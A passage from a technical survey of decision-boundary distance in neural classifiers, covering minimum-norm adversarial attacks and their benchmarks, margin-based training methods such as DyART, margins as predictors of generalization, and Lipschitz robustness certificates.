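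The search ends on the boundary, so $t$ can never be smaller than the boundary distance $d$. The theorem supplies the other half. For any factor $\rho$ between $\sqrt{2}$ and 2, there is a radius $\sigma$ such that every input closer than $\sigma$ to the boundary satisfies

$$d \le t \le \rho\, d.$$

The theorem assumes that the score is infinitely differentiable, that its gradient is nonzero everywhere on the boundary, and that the score is positive outside some large ball, which keeps the boundary bounded. A ReLU network violates the first assumption at its kinks. Brau and colleagues argue that such a network can be treated as a rounded version of a smooth function that meets the conditions. However, a smooth function that closely follows a sharp kink has a very large Hessian there, which can make the guaranteed radius tiny.

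The proof combines two facts about inputs close to the boundary. The gradient at the input is within some angle $\alpha$ of the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary around that point stays inside a thin slab. If the slab extends $\beta d$ beyond the nearest point, a line in the gradient direction must cross the boundary within a length of

$$\frac{(1 + \beta)\,d}{\cos\alpha}.$$

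Setting $\beta = \cos 2\alpha$ turns this into $2\cos(\alpha)\,d$, so $\rho = 2\cos\alpha$.

Brau and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the radius $\sigma$. It is a constant times the smallest gradient norm near the boundary, divided by the largest Hessian norm there. For a linear score, the Hessian is zero, so the radius is infinite. If the gradient almost vanishes near the boundary, the guaranteed radius is close to zero. Their preferred factor, $\rho \approx 1.461$, maximizes the constant at about 0.135.

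Inside that guaranteed radius, a factor of 1.461 is quite loose. The earlier curvature bound implies that $t$ is at most about 16% larger than $d$ if the same Hessian bound holds along the search path and around the input. The theorem is more useful if the real $\sigma$ is much larger than its lower bound. No formula gives the real $\sigma$ for a trained network, so Brau and colleagues estimated it from data.

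### What the line search achieved

They tested four networks, trained on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing images, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. They computed the reference distance with a slow search that minimizes the perturbation's size plus a penalty for not changing the prediction. The search takes up to 10,000 optimization steps for each penalty weight and adjusts the weight 12 times.

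| Average $\ell_2$ distance | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow search | 1.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 2.62 |
| DeepFool | 1.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 3.14 |
| Line search ($t$) | 1.65 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 3.67 |
| Estimated $\sigma$ for $\rho \approx 1.461$ | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-10 the average $t$ was 2.2 times the average from the slow search, so the factor of 1.461 did not hold for some images. The slow search is also an attack and may miss the nearest point, so the true ratio could be larger. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found an average excess of only 6% along the gradient direction, but their network had two classes and did not use raw pixels.

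The last row estimates how close to the boundary an image must be for the bound to hold. Brau and colleagues took a random 60% of the test images and found the smallest distance at which $t$ exceeded 1.461 times the reference distance. For CIFAR-10, this smallest distance was 0.13, about a quarter of the average distance, so the bound does not cover a typical image.

The root-finding algorithm also mattered. The figures above come from repeatedly halving an interval. When Brau and colleagues used Newton's method along the line instead, the CIFAR-10 radius fell from 0.13 to 0.01. According to them, such failures occur because Newton's method sometimes skips the first crossing and finds a later one.

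As a final check, they ran four attacks with perturbations no larger than $t/1.461$. If the bound holds, no such attack can succeed on an image within the estimated radius. None did on MNIST or the traffic signs, but an attack succeeded on one image in each of the other two datasets. The estimated radius was therefore too large for those two networks, and $t/1.461$ is not a certificate when the radius is estimated from a sample of images. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some radius exists.

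### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

A *minimum-norm attack* searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whereas many other attacks search for any perturbation within a fixed size limit that does so. DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, and *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) identifies two reasons why its perturbations are too large.

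DeepFool can overestimate the distance by overshooting the boundary. It stops at the first point it finds with a new prediction, which may lie well past the boundary. Many of its perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network still changed the prediction after being shortened by nearly 10%.

The other is direction. The smallest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it should be parallel to the score's gradient at the point where it ends, and the cosine of the angle between them should be 1. For DeepFool, the cosine averaged 0.89 on a small network but only 0.14 (an angle of about 82 degrees) on ResNet-18, a much deeper network.

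Their revised attack adds a projection to DeepFool. It runs DeepFool until the prediction changes, uses the gradient there to approximate the boundary by a hyperplane, and moves to the point on the hyperplane nearest the *original* input. If the classifier still makes its original prediction at the new point, the attack repeats the process. In the ellipse example, one projection followed by more Newton steps reduces the distance from 0.566 to 0.559, compared with a true distance of 0.558.

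Other attacks keep the perturbation small in different ways. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) takes gradient steps and projects each result onto a sphere around the original input. It shrinks the sphere when the attack succeeds and enlarges it when the attack fails. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) uses linear approximations, as DeepFool does, but its more elaborate projections reduce the perturbation while keeping the point near the boundary.

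Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these attacks on several networks. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ distance, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
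| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

SuperDeepFool did not always find the smallest distance. On a robustly trained MNIST network, its median distance was 1.37, while an attack called ALMA reached 1.26 using about twenty times as many gradients. DeepFool's median on that network was 5.31.

DeepFool overestimates distances by different factors for different networks, which makes it unreliable for comparing them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. DeepFool's median distance was 0.90 with the layer and 0.40 without it, while SuperDeepFool, the better attack, gave medians of 0.21 and 0.16. DeepFool's results would imply that max-pooling more than doubles robustness, but the increase measured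 with SuperDeepFool is about 30%.

This makes some earlier measurements harder to interpret. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track the average distance to the decision boundary during training. The measured distance rose sharply after the first epoch and then declined, even while test accuracy was still improving. Mickisch and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool gives only an upper bound. The true distance probably fell too, but part of the measured decline could reflect DeepFool's estimates getting closer to the true distance as the network changed.

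### Measuring the distance in practice

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these comparisons, testing 102 implementations of 20 attacks with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image they kept the smallest distance any attack found, then scored each attack by how close it came to those distances over the test set. An attack that matched the smallest distance on every image would score 100%.

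For $\ell_2$ perturbations on CIFAR-10, DDN ranked first with 92.9%. DeepFool scored 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another, but it stops at its first success and so used only part of its allowance. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so even the best attack in each norm missed some smaller perturbations that others found.

The rankings also depend on the setup and the software. DDN came first on ImageNet in this benchmark, but in the comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues its ImageNet median was 1.7 times FAB's. One strong $\ell_1$ attack scored 90.9% in its original implementation but about 26% in a library whose default of five restarts used up the allowance.

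Given this evidence, the best practice is to run several strong attacks and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each input. A line search back toward the original input can then remove any overshoot. Cinà and colleagues also check that each attack succeeds on every image when the perturbation can be arbitrarily large, since a failure suggests a faulty attack or setup. The result is still only an upper bound on the true distance, and a lower bound requires a certificate. Gradient masking can also mislead several gradient-based attacks at once.

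### The one-step ratio against attack distances

Few studies have directly tested the geometric margin against strong attacks. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) calculated the margin and the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack for 1,000 validation images on an ImageNet network, and did the same on an MNIST network. The two measures were highly correlated on both networks, and Etmann and colleagues consider the margin an adequate approximation.

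The researchers trained the networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, which they suspected made the ImageNet networks more linear, so the linear steps may be less accurate on ordinary networks. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the values agree, because the correlation would be perfect even if every margin were half the true distance.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* compares the margin with a modified DeepFool that can take smaller steps, keeps pixel values in range and steps back after crossing the boundary. The margin was accurate only for inputs whose DeepFool distance was very small. This fits the finding by Szymkowiak and colleagues that DeepFool's first step usually stops short of the boundary on ImageNet classifiers. This error is also compatible with the high correlations, because a margin that underestimates large distances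 can still rank most inputs correctly.

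## What does the margin achieve as a training target and as a predictor?

Networks trained to enlarge their geometric margins resist simple attacks better than ordinary networks. The evidence from strong attacks comes from training on a different target, the true distance to the boundary, and the gain over standard methods is small. The margin predicts accuracy on new data poorly when measured in input space, where it estimates robustness, and better when measured in a network's hidden layers. Across eight collections of networks, its average rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.24 in input space and 0.51 in the first hidden layer.

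### Training on the ratio

For an input with correct class $y$, a rival class $j$ and a target distance $\gamma$, the large-margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues is

$$\max\left\{0,\; \gamma - \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_q}\right\}.$$

They either sum the losses over all rival classes or take the largest. They also apply the loss to hidden layers, treating each one's output as the input to the remaining layers and taking the gradient with respect to that output.

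The margin loss has a derivative with respect to the input in its denominator, so differentiating the loss with respect to the weights during training produces mixed second derivatives, which need a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues avoid them by treating the denominator as a constant during differentiation and recomputing it at the next step. On MNIST this made almost no difference to accuracy. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss.

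For a linear score without a constant term, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the exact derivative of the margin with respect to $w$ is the part of $x/\|w\|_2$ perpendicular to $w$, so a small step turns $w$ without lengthening it. With the shortcut of holding the denominator constant, the derivative is all of $x/\|w\|_2$, so the step also lengthens $w$. This is harmless here because lengthening $w$ doesn't move the boundary.

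In a network, the shortcut means that a smaller gradient no longer directly lowers the loss. This drops half of the formula, but it also removes an incentive for gradient masking, because flattening the score around the training inputs would lower the exact loss even if the boundary did not move.

On full, clean data, the margin loss and cross-entropy gave the same accuracy, 99.4% on MNIST and 78% on ImageNet. The margin loss did better when labels were wrong or training images were few. With 80% of the MNIST training labels replaced by wrong ones, the best margin-trained network reached 96.4% test accuracy, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. With 68 training images, the advantage was about 3.7 percentage points.

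The robustness results are harder to trust. On ImageNet, margin training raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 33% to 44%. Elsayed and colleagues tested only this attack, which uses the signs of the loss gradient, and a version that repeats it in small steps. The one-step attack was not strong, since it left an ordinary network with 33% accuracy, while the minimum-norm attacks in the previous section fooled such networks with tiny perturbations.

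The size of the target also matters. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the target $\gamma$ was at least 5,000, but the average input-space margin on test images was only about 100 after training, compared with about 70 after training with cross-entropy. A typical image therefore never came close to the target, and the loss mostly pushed up the average margin.

### Gradient penalties from the same formula

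Maximizing the ratio directly is an ill-posed problem, as Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas point out, because rescaling the score changes the numerator and the denominator together. One remedy, familiar from support vector machines, is to require a score margin of at least 1 and minimize the gradient norm. This works only if the classifier can separate the training data. The alternative is to hold the gradient norm near 1 and raise the score margin, which leads to losses such as

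$$L(y f(x)) + \lambda \left(\|\nabla f(x)\|_q - 1\right)^2,$$

where $L$ falls as the score margin rises and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term, the *gradient penalty*.

Researchers were already using such penalties in generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to distinguish real data from another network's imitations. The penalties made training more stable, but outside one version of these networks, little theory explained why. The derivation suggests that the penalties turn the distinguishing network into a large-margin classifier. It also shows which norm of the gradient to penalize, such as the $\ell_1$ norm to enlarge $\ell_\infty$ distances.

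On an artificial dataset of two nested spirals, the average margin was about 0.25 without a penalty and between 0.31 and 0.85 with one, depending on the penalty and the norm. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas say the penalty typically increased the margin two- to threefold.

A penalty applied only at the training inputs can also cause gradient masking. Applying it at points between the two classes, as some generative adversarial networks do, covers more of the path to the boundary. If the gradient norm were at most 1 everywhere, the score margin would be a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a limit of this kind built in.

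### Training on the true distance

In 2023, DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training) replaced the ratio with the boundary distance itself. Its key step is a formula for how this distance changes with the weights. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) proves the formula for every $\ell_p$ norm.

Let $\hat{x}$ be the boundary point nearest to $x$, and suppose that a small change of weights raises the score at $\hat{x}$ from 0 to $\delta$. The boundary then retreats until the score has fallen by $\delta$. Near $\hat{x}$ the score falls by at most $\|\nabla_x f(\hat{x})\|_q$ per unit of distance, so the boundary moves by $\delta / \|\nabla_x f(\hat{x})\|_q$. If $R$ is the boundary distance and $\theta$ stands for the weights, then

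$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\nabla_\theta f(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_x f(\hat{x})\|_q}.$$

This is the geometric margin's formula applied at the boundary, where the linear approximation is accurate. It needs no second derivatives.

The earlier score with a kink shows the difference. Its slope is −1 up to $x = 1$ and −4 from there to the boundary. Adding 0.1 to the score everywhere increases the geometric margin at $x = 0$ by 0.1 but moves the boundary by only $0.1/4 = 0.025$, which is the value the new formula gives.

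Xu and colleagues first used the formula to study ordinary adversarial training. For two partly trained networks, they calculated whether one training step on a batch of images moved the boundary toward or away from each image. In both networks, the boundary moved closer to about 29% of the images that were within 8/255 of it in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The step made these vulnerable images less robust even though they were in the training batch.

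DyART is designed to prevent this with a loss proportional to $e^{-\alpha R}$, which gives more weight to images with a smaller distance $R$ and ignores those beyond a threshold. With the CIFAR-10 settings, $\alpha = 3$ and a threshold of 16/255, an image just inside the threshold still gets 83% of the weight of an image on the boundary, so most of the prioritizing comes from the threshold. In the one-step test on a network without previous robust training, among images within 4/255 of the boundary, DyART reduced the share whose distance decreased from 29.2% to 15.3%.

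Finding $\hat{x}$ takes the most computation, because an accurate search needs a gradient for every class. Xu and colleagues replace the highest rival score with a smooth approximation that is never smaller than that score, so the search needs only one gradient for all the rival classes. The resulting boundary is never farther from the image than the real one, so increasing the distance to it raises a lower bound on the true distance. The search takes 20 iterations per image.

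The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the same network design. The perturbed columns show accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, at three $\ell_\infty$ perturbation sizes.

| Training method | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES, which balances clean and robust accuracy | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
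| MAIL-TRADES, which weights images by score margin | 83.96 | 69.11 | 50.14 | 16.98 |
| GAIRAT, which weights images by attack steps needed | 86.59 | 64.64 | 38.16 | 7.55 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |

At 8/255, DyART beat adversarial training by 1.5 points and TRADES by 0.4, but TRADES did better than DyART at 16/255. DyART's lead was larger over the two methods that weight images by a proxy for distance. Training data mattered more than the choice among the best methods. When Xu and colleagues added images from a generative model, DyART's accuracy at 8/255 rose to 63.89%.

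These results are from 2023, and they are useful for comparing the methods but not for judging the best accuracy available today. More recent theory, discussed below, offers two reasons why large distances are hard to reach.

### Predicting accuracy on new data

The *generalization gap* is the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* estimates it from training data alone:

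1. Compute the geometric margin of each correctly classified training image, at the input and at three hidden layers.
2. Divide each layer's margins by a measure of how widely that layer's outputs are spread.
3. Summarize each layer by five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and an upper and a lower limit that exclude outliers.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers, using networks whose gap is known.

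Step 2 is necessary because hidden layers have no fixed scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction, and therefore every input-space margin, unchanged, but it makes the margins measured between the two layers ten times larger.

The fit was very good. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the gap that the formula explains. The held-out column averages over networks not used in the fit.

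| Networks | Adjusted $R^2$ | Held-out $R^2$ | Adjusted $R^2$, best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 216 residual, CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 324 residual, CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

This success is little evidence of robustness. In one comparison, a network with 85.1% test accuracy had larger hidden-layer margins than one with 55.2%, but slightly smaller margins in input space. The formula also requires a pool of similar networks with known gaps, and its coefficients may not work for other kinds of network.

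### A bound, and where it falls short

Chuang and colleagues gave gradient-normalized margins a theoretical basis. They split the network into early layers, which turn an input into features, and a classifier that acts on those features. For fixed early layers and $m$ training inputs, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error rate on new data is at most

$$\hat{E}_\gamma + \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[L_c V_c\right] + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

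Here $\hat{E}_\gamma$ is the share of training inputs with a margin of at most $\gamma$, measured in feature space. $V_c$ measures how scattered the features of class $c$ are, as the average transport distance between two random samples of them. $L_c$ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. The bound is small when margins are large and each class forms a tight cluster.

Chuang and colleagues set $L_c$ to 1 in their experiments because the margin of a ReLU network changes at a rate very close to 1 almost everywhere. But the margin can jump at a kink, as in the example above, where it drops from 2 to 0.5 at $x = 1$. If inputs can fall on both sides of that point, no finite Lipschitz constant exists. The theorem therefore motivates the measure they tested but does not guarantee it.

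Margins divided by the scatter of the features were tested on data from a 2020 competition with eight tasks. Each task was to rank a collection of trained networks by how well they generalize. The score, from 0 to 100, is a form of mutual information designed to be hard to raise through accidental correlations. The normalized margins beat the earlier margin measures on six tasks. In three of the six, the winner used the plain score margin with a different normalization, not the geometric margin. The best score was 45.61, but the geometric version scored at most 0.61 on Fashion-MNIST.

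### When margins predict and when they fail

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* reports the most thorough test on the same eight tasks. For each task, it uses Kendall's correlation to compare the networks' ranking by average margin with their ranking by test accuracy. Kendall's correlation is the share of network pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, so a value of 0.24 means that the two rankings agree on about 62% of pairs.

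| Average Kendall correlation | Geometric margin | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| First hidden layer | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Input space, main data directions only | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The modified DeepFool search described earlier measures distances to the boundary more accurately, but using it did not improve the predictions in input space and barely changed them in the hidden layer. Inaccurate distances therefore don't explain why the predictions failed. Even a good estimate of robustness is a weak predictor of accuracy on new data.

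Input-space margins predicted well on some tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 for networks trained on photographs of house numbers, but the correlation was slightly negative on flower images and Fashion-MNIST. The margins ranked networks fairly well when only the width or depth changed, but not when the batch size or learning rate changed.

Hidden layers have a different weakness, in that the result depends on which layer is used. For one task the correlation was 0.80 in the first hidden layer and 0.11 in the last. The first layer was best on average, but nobody can tell in advance which layer will work. The regression method was also less reliable here than in its original tests. With hidden-layer margins, held-out $R^2$ was between 0.63 and 0.93 on six tasks, but only 0.30 and 0.38 on the other two.

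The last row of the table covers a search restricted to the directions in which the training images vary most, the leading three to eight principal components of each dataset. The rationale is that the nearest boundary point usually lies in a direction that has little to do with how real images differ. The formula keeps the score gap and replaces the gradient with its projection onto those components. Here the more accurate search did help, raising the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.66.

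Projection never lengthens the gradient, so the restricted margin is at least as large as the ordinary one. The restricted margin predicts accuracy better, but it would exaggerate robustness because an attacker can still use the directions it excludes.

### Random noise

Random noise gives another example of how different the nearest boundary point can be from a typical change to an image. Suppose the boundary is flat and at distance $r$, and noise of total length $t$ points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. For large $d$, that part is approximately $tz/\sqrt{d}$, where $z$ is a standard normal random number. The prediction changes when

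$$\frac{t z}{\sqrt{d}} > r.$$

When $t = r\sqrt{d}$, the noise changes the prediction only if $z > 1$, which happens about 16% of the time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so random noise must be about 55 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the prediction that often. Noise 24 times as long changes it about 1% of the time.

A network can be accurate on noisy images and still have a decision boundary very close to each of them. For a flat boundary, average-case robustness increases with distance to the boundary, but the two differ by a large factor, so accuracy on noisy images is weak evidence that a network can resist an attacker.

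The factor of 55 depends on the boundary staying nearly flat over the whole length of the noise, not just near the closest point. At the centre of a spherical boundary, the boundary is at distance $r$ in every direction, so the factor is 1.

### Minimum and average margin

The minimum margin over a dataset is the margin of its most vulnerable input, while the average margin summarizes the whole dataset. Support vector machines maximize the minimum. Gradient penalties are meant to increase the average, and most of the predictors above use an average or a set of quantiles.

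Even in the simple example with inputs at −1 and +1, the average and minimum distances rank thresholds differently. The average is 1 for any threshold between the inputs, while the minimum is largest at the best threshold, 0.

A single mislabelled image can bring the minimum margin close to zero. Mislabelled training images also affect the average margin. In the label-noise experiments in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, they reduced the margins of correctly labelled images in the same network. For robustness at a fixed attack size, the share of inputs whose margin exceeds that size is more useful, and the accuracy table for DyART estimates this share.

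### Why large distances are hard to reach

Two theoretical papers from March 2026 address these two quantities. von Berg and colleagues study the average boundary distance, taken over all data and not just the training set. They consider noisy data on which no available classifier can avoid some errors, and a classifier that nevertheless fits the training set better than the noise should allow. With $n$ training inputs of dimension $d$ and $p \ge n$ parameters, they prove that its average distance is, with high probability, at most of the order of

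$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}.$$

Fitting the data while keeping a large average distance therefore takes about $nd$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, that is about 154 million. With $p = n$ parameters, the limit on the average distance is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55.

These figures leave out unknown constants, so 154 million isn't a threshold for real networks. The theorem covers finite sets of classifiers, where $p$ is the logarithm of their number, and assumes that the data behave somewhat like a high-dimensional Gaussian. If images vary in fewer dimensions than they have pixels, fewer parameters are needed. Extra parameters are necessary but not sufficient, since a large network can still have a boundary close to the data.

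In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that the average distance and test accuracy both rose with network width. This agrees with the earlier finding that input-space margins rank networks that differ in width fairly well.

The other result concerns time. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* analyses gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, on the two inputs at −1 and +1. The network has two ReLU units and computes

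$$f(x) = \max(0, w_1 x + b_1) - \max(0, w_2 x + b_2).$$

Once each unit responds only to its own input, the threshold is at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps $t$, because the exponential loss produces smaller updates as the scores rise. The threshold therefore approaches its best position, 0, at the rate $1/\ln t$, except for a negligible set of starting weights.

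Halving the remaining error requires squaring the number of steps. If the numerator is 1 and the denominator is $\ln t$, the threshold is at 0.14 after a thousand steps, 0.07 after a million and 0.04 after a trillion. All of this happens after the network has learned to classify both inputs correctly.

The proof covers only this tiny network. The paper argues, but doesn't prove, that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since they can contain the same slow dynamics. For linear models, gradient descent is known to converge much faster if the steps grow as the loss shrinks. In a ReLU network, such large steps could overshoot or switch units off permanently.

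## When does a margin become a guarantee?

A margin becomes a guarantee when its denominator is an upper bound on the gradient norm over a whole region, and the resulting radius stays inside that region. The prediction provably cannot change within this radius, which is called a *certificate*. Bounds that take little computation are often much too large, which makes the certificates small. For one ordinary network, the typical certificate was about 80 times smaller than the perturbations an attack found. Tighter bounds take more computation, and finding the exact distance to the decision boundary of a ReLU network is NP-hard. Randomized smoothing works with any network, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

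### From one gradient to a region

The geometric margin alone proves nothing, because the gradient at one input places no limit on the gradients nearby. Suppose instead that $L$ bounds the dual norm of the gradient at every point within distance $R$ of $x$, and that $f(x)$ is positive. For a perturbation $\delta$ no longer than $R$, adding up the slopes along the straight path from $x$ to $x + \delta$ gives

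$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla f(x + t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt \;\ge\; f(x) - L\,\|\delta\|,$$

where the last step applies Hölder's inequality at each point of the path. The right-hand side is positive as long as $\|\delta\| < f(x)/L$. The prediction therefore cannot change within the radius

$$\min\left\{\frac{f(x)}{L},\; R\right\}.$$

The cap at $R$ is needed because a longer path leaves the region where $L$ is valid. The proof also covers ReLU networks, because their score along any straight path consists of finitely many linear pieces, and $L$ limits the slope of each.

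For example, a one-dimensional score with $f(0) = 1$ might have slope −0.1 up to $x = 0.5$ and slope −10 after that. It is still 0.95 at $x = 0.5$, but it reaches zero at $x = 0.595$.

| Radius at $x = 0$ | Where the gradient bound holds | Gradient bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric margin | at the input only | 0.1 | 10 |
| Best local certificate | within 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Global certificate | everywhere | 10 | 0.1 |
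| True distance | – | – | 0.595 |

The geometric margin is 17 times too large. The ratio in the local certificate is also 10, but the cap limits the certificate to 0.5. Any larger region includes some of the steep part, which raises the gradient bound to 10 and lowers the certificate to 0.1.

A separate gradient bound for each radius would close the remaining gap. If $L(s)$ bounds the gradient norm within distance $s$, the same proof shows that a step of length $t$ lowers the score by at most $\int_0^t L(s)\,ds$. In the example, this integral reaches 1 at exactly $t = 0.595$.

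### The local theorem for several classes

With several classes, each rival needs its own gradient bound. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved that a classifier with continuously differentiable scores keeps its prediction $c$ within the radius

$$\max_{R>0}\; \min\left\{ \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\max_{\|z-x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla f_c(z) - \nabla f_j(z)\|_q},\; R \right\}.$$

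CLEVER estimates the maximum gradient norm within radius $R$ by sampling, but a certificate requires a proven upper bound on it. Enlarging $R$ raises the cap on the certified radius but may also increase the maximum gradient norm, so a binary search is used to find the best $R$. For linear scores, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

Hein and Andriushchenko bounded the maximum size of the gradient near an input for networks with one hidden layer. If the input moves by at most $R$, the input to a hidden unit changes by at most $R$ times the norm of that unit's weights, so the unit's slope stays within a known range. Combining the worst cases over all pairs of units then bounds the gradient. The technique extends to more layers in principle, but the amount of computation grows rapidly.

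They argue for local bounds because an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep between classes, so the steep parts determine any global bound. In their experiments, certificates from a global bound were on average 13% to 69% as large as the local ones, depending on the dataset and training method.

A small certificate can result from a loose bound rather than a fragile classifier. For kernel classifiers on MNIST, a new training penalty raised the average distance an attack needed from 1.91 to 3.12, yet the average certificate fell from 0.058 to 0.045. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute the weak certificates to their bound, which takes the worst case for each term of a long sum.

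### Global constants and the factors √2 and 2

A gradient bound that holds everywhere is a Lipschitz constant, which needs no cap and is the same for every input. If $L_{cj}$ is a Lipschitz constant of the difference $f_c - f_j$, the certified radius is the smallest value of $(f_c(x) - f_j(x))/L_{cj}$ over the rival classes $j$. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses this radius in training in place of the distance to the boundary. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that computes the constants for all pairs of classes in advance, so certifying an output only requires comparing its score gaps with them.

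Many methods use a single constant $L$ for all classes, which puts an extra factor in the denominator. The factor depends on what $L$ bounds.

The factor is $\sqrt 2$ if $L$ bounds the change in the whole vector of scores, with both inputs and outputs measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. The gap between two scores is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that contains one 1, one −1 and zeros. That vector has length $\sqrt 2$, so the gap changes by at most $\sqrt 2\, L\|\delta\|_2$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) derived this version of the certificate in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

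The factor is 2 under the weaker assumption that $L$ bounds each score's rate of change separately, because the winning score can then fall by $L\|\delta\|$ while the rival's score rises by the same amount.

For a vector bound in another $\ell_p$ norm, Luo and colleagues prove that the factor is $2^{1-1/p}$. This gives $\sqrt 2$ for $\ell_2$ and 2 for $\ell_\infty$, where bounding the vector is the same as bounding each score.

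Either factor can be exact, but a single constant can also make the certified radius much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. In an earlier example, two linear scores had gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(9, 0)$ and a gap of 1.

| What $L$ bounds | Value of $L$ | Denominator | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the scores | 1 | $L$ | 1 |
| Vector of scores | 13.5 | $\sqrt2\,L$ | 0.053 |
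| Each score separately | 10 | $2L$ | 0.05 |

The true distance is 1. The other two certificates are about 20 times too small because they don't account for the scores rising and falling together. Tsuzuku and colleagues partly correct this with a variant for networks that end in a linear layer. They multiply a Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers by $\|w_c - w_j\|_2$, the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer.

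### Why the bounds are loose

The simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of its *spectral norm*, the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. The product is a valid bound, but it describes the worst case, in which the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most.

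Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the layers' norms is 100. Inactive units make the bound even looser, and the error compounds with depth. If each of ten layers makes the bound twice as loose, the final bound is 1,024 times too large.

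Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the sources of looseness in the certificate for a small convolutional network. With ordinary training, their bound was about 40 times the largest gradient norm they could find anywhere. Using the largest gradient near each input instead would have improved the certificate by only another 13%, and the perturbations DeepFool found would still have been 1.8 times as large. The median certificate was 0.012, compared with a median DeepFool distance of 0.97. Training that penalized the bound reduced the three factors from 40, 1.13 and 1.8 to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and raised the median certificate to 1.02. These factors are approximate, since a search can miss the largest gradient and DeepFool overestimates distances.

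A bound can also overstate robustness. Software usually estimates a spectral norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term to correct for this. With 128 random starting vectors, the chance that the corrected value is still too small is less than one in a trillion.

### Why exact verification is hard

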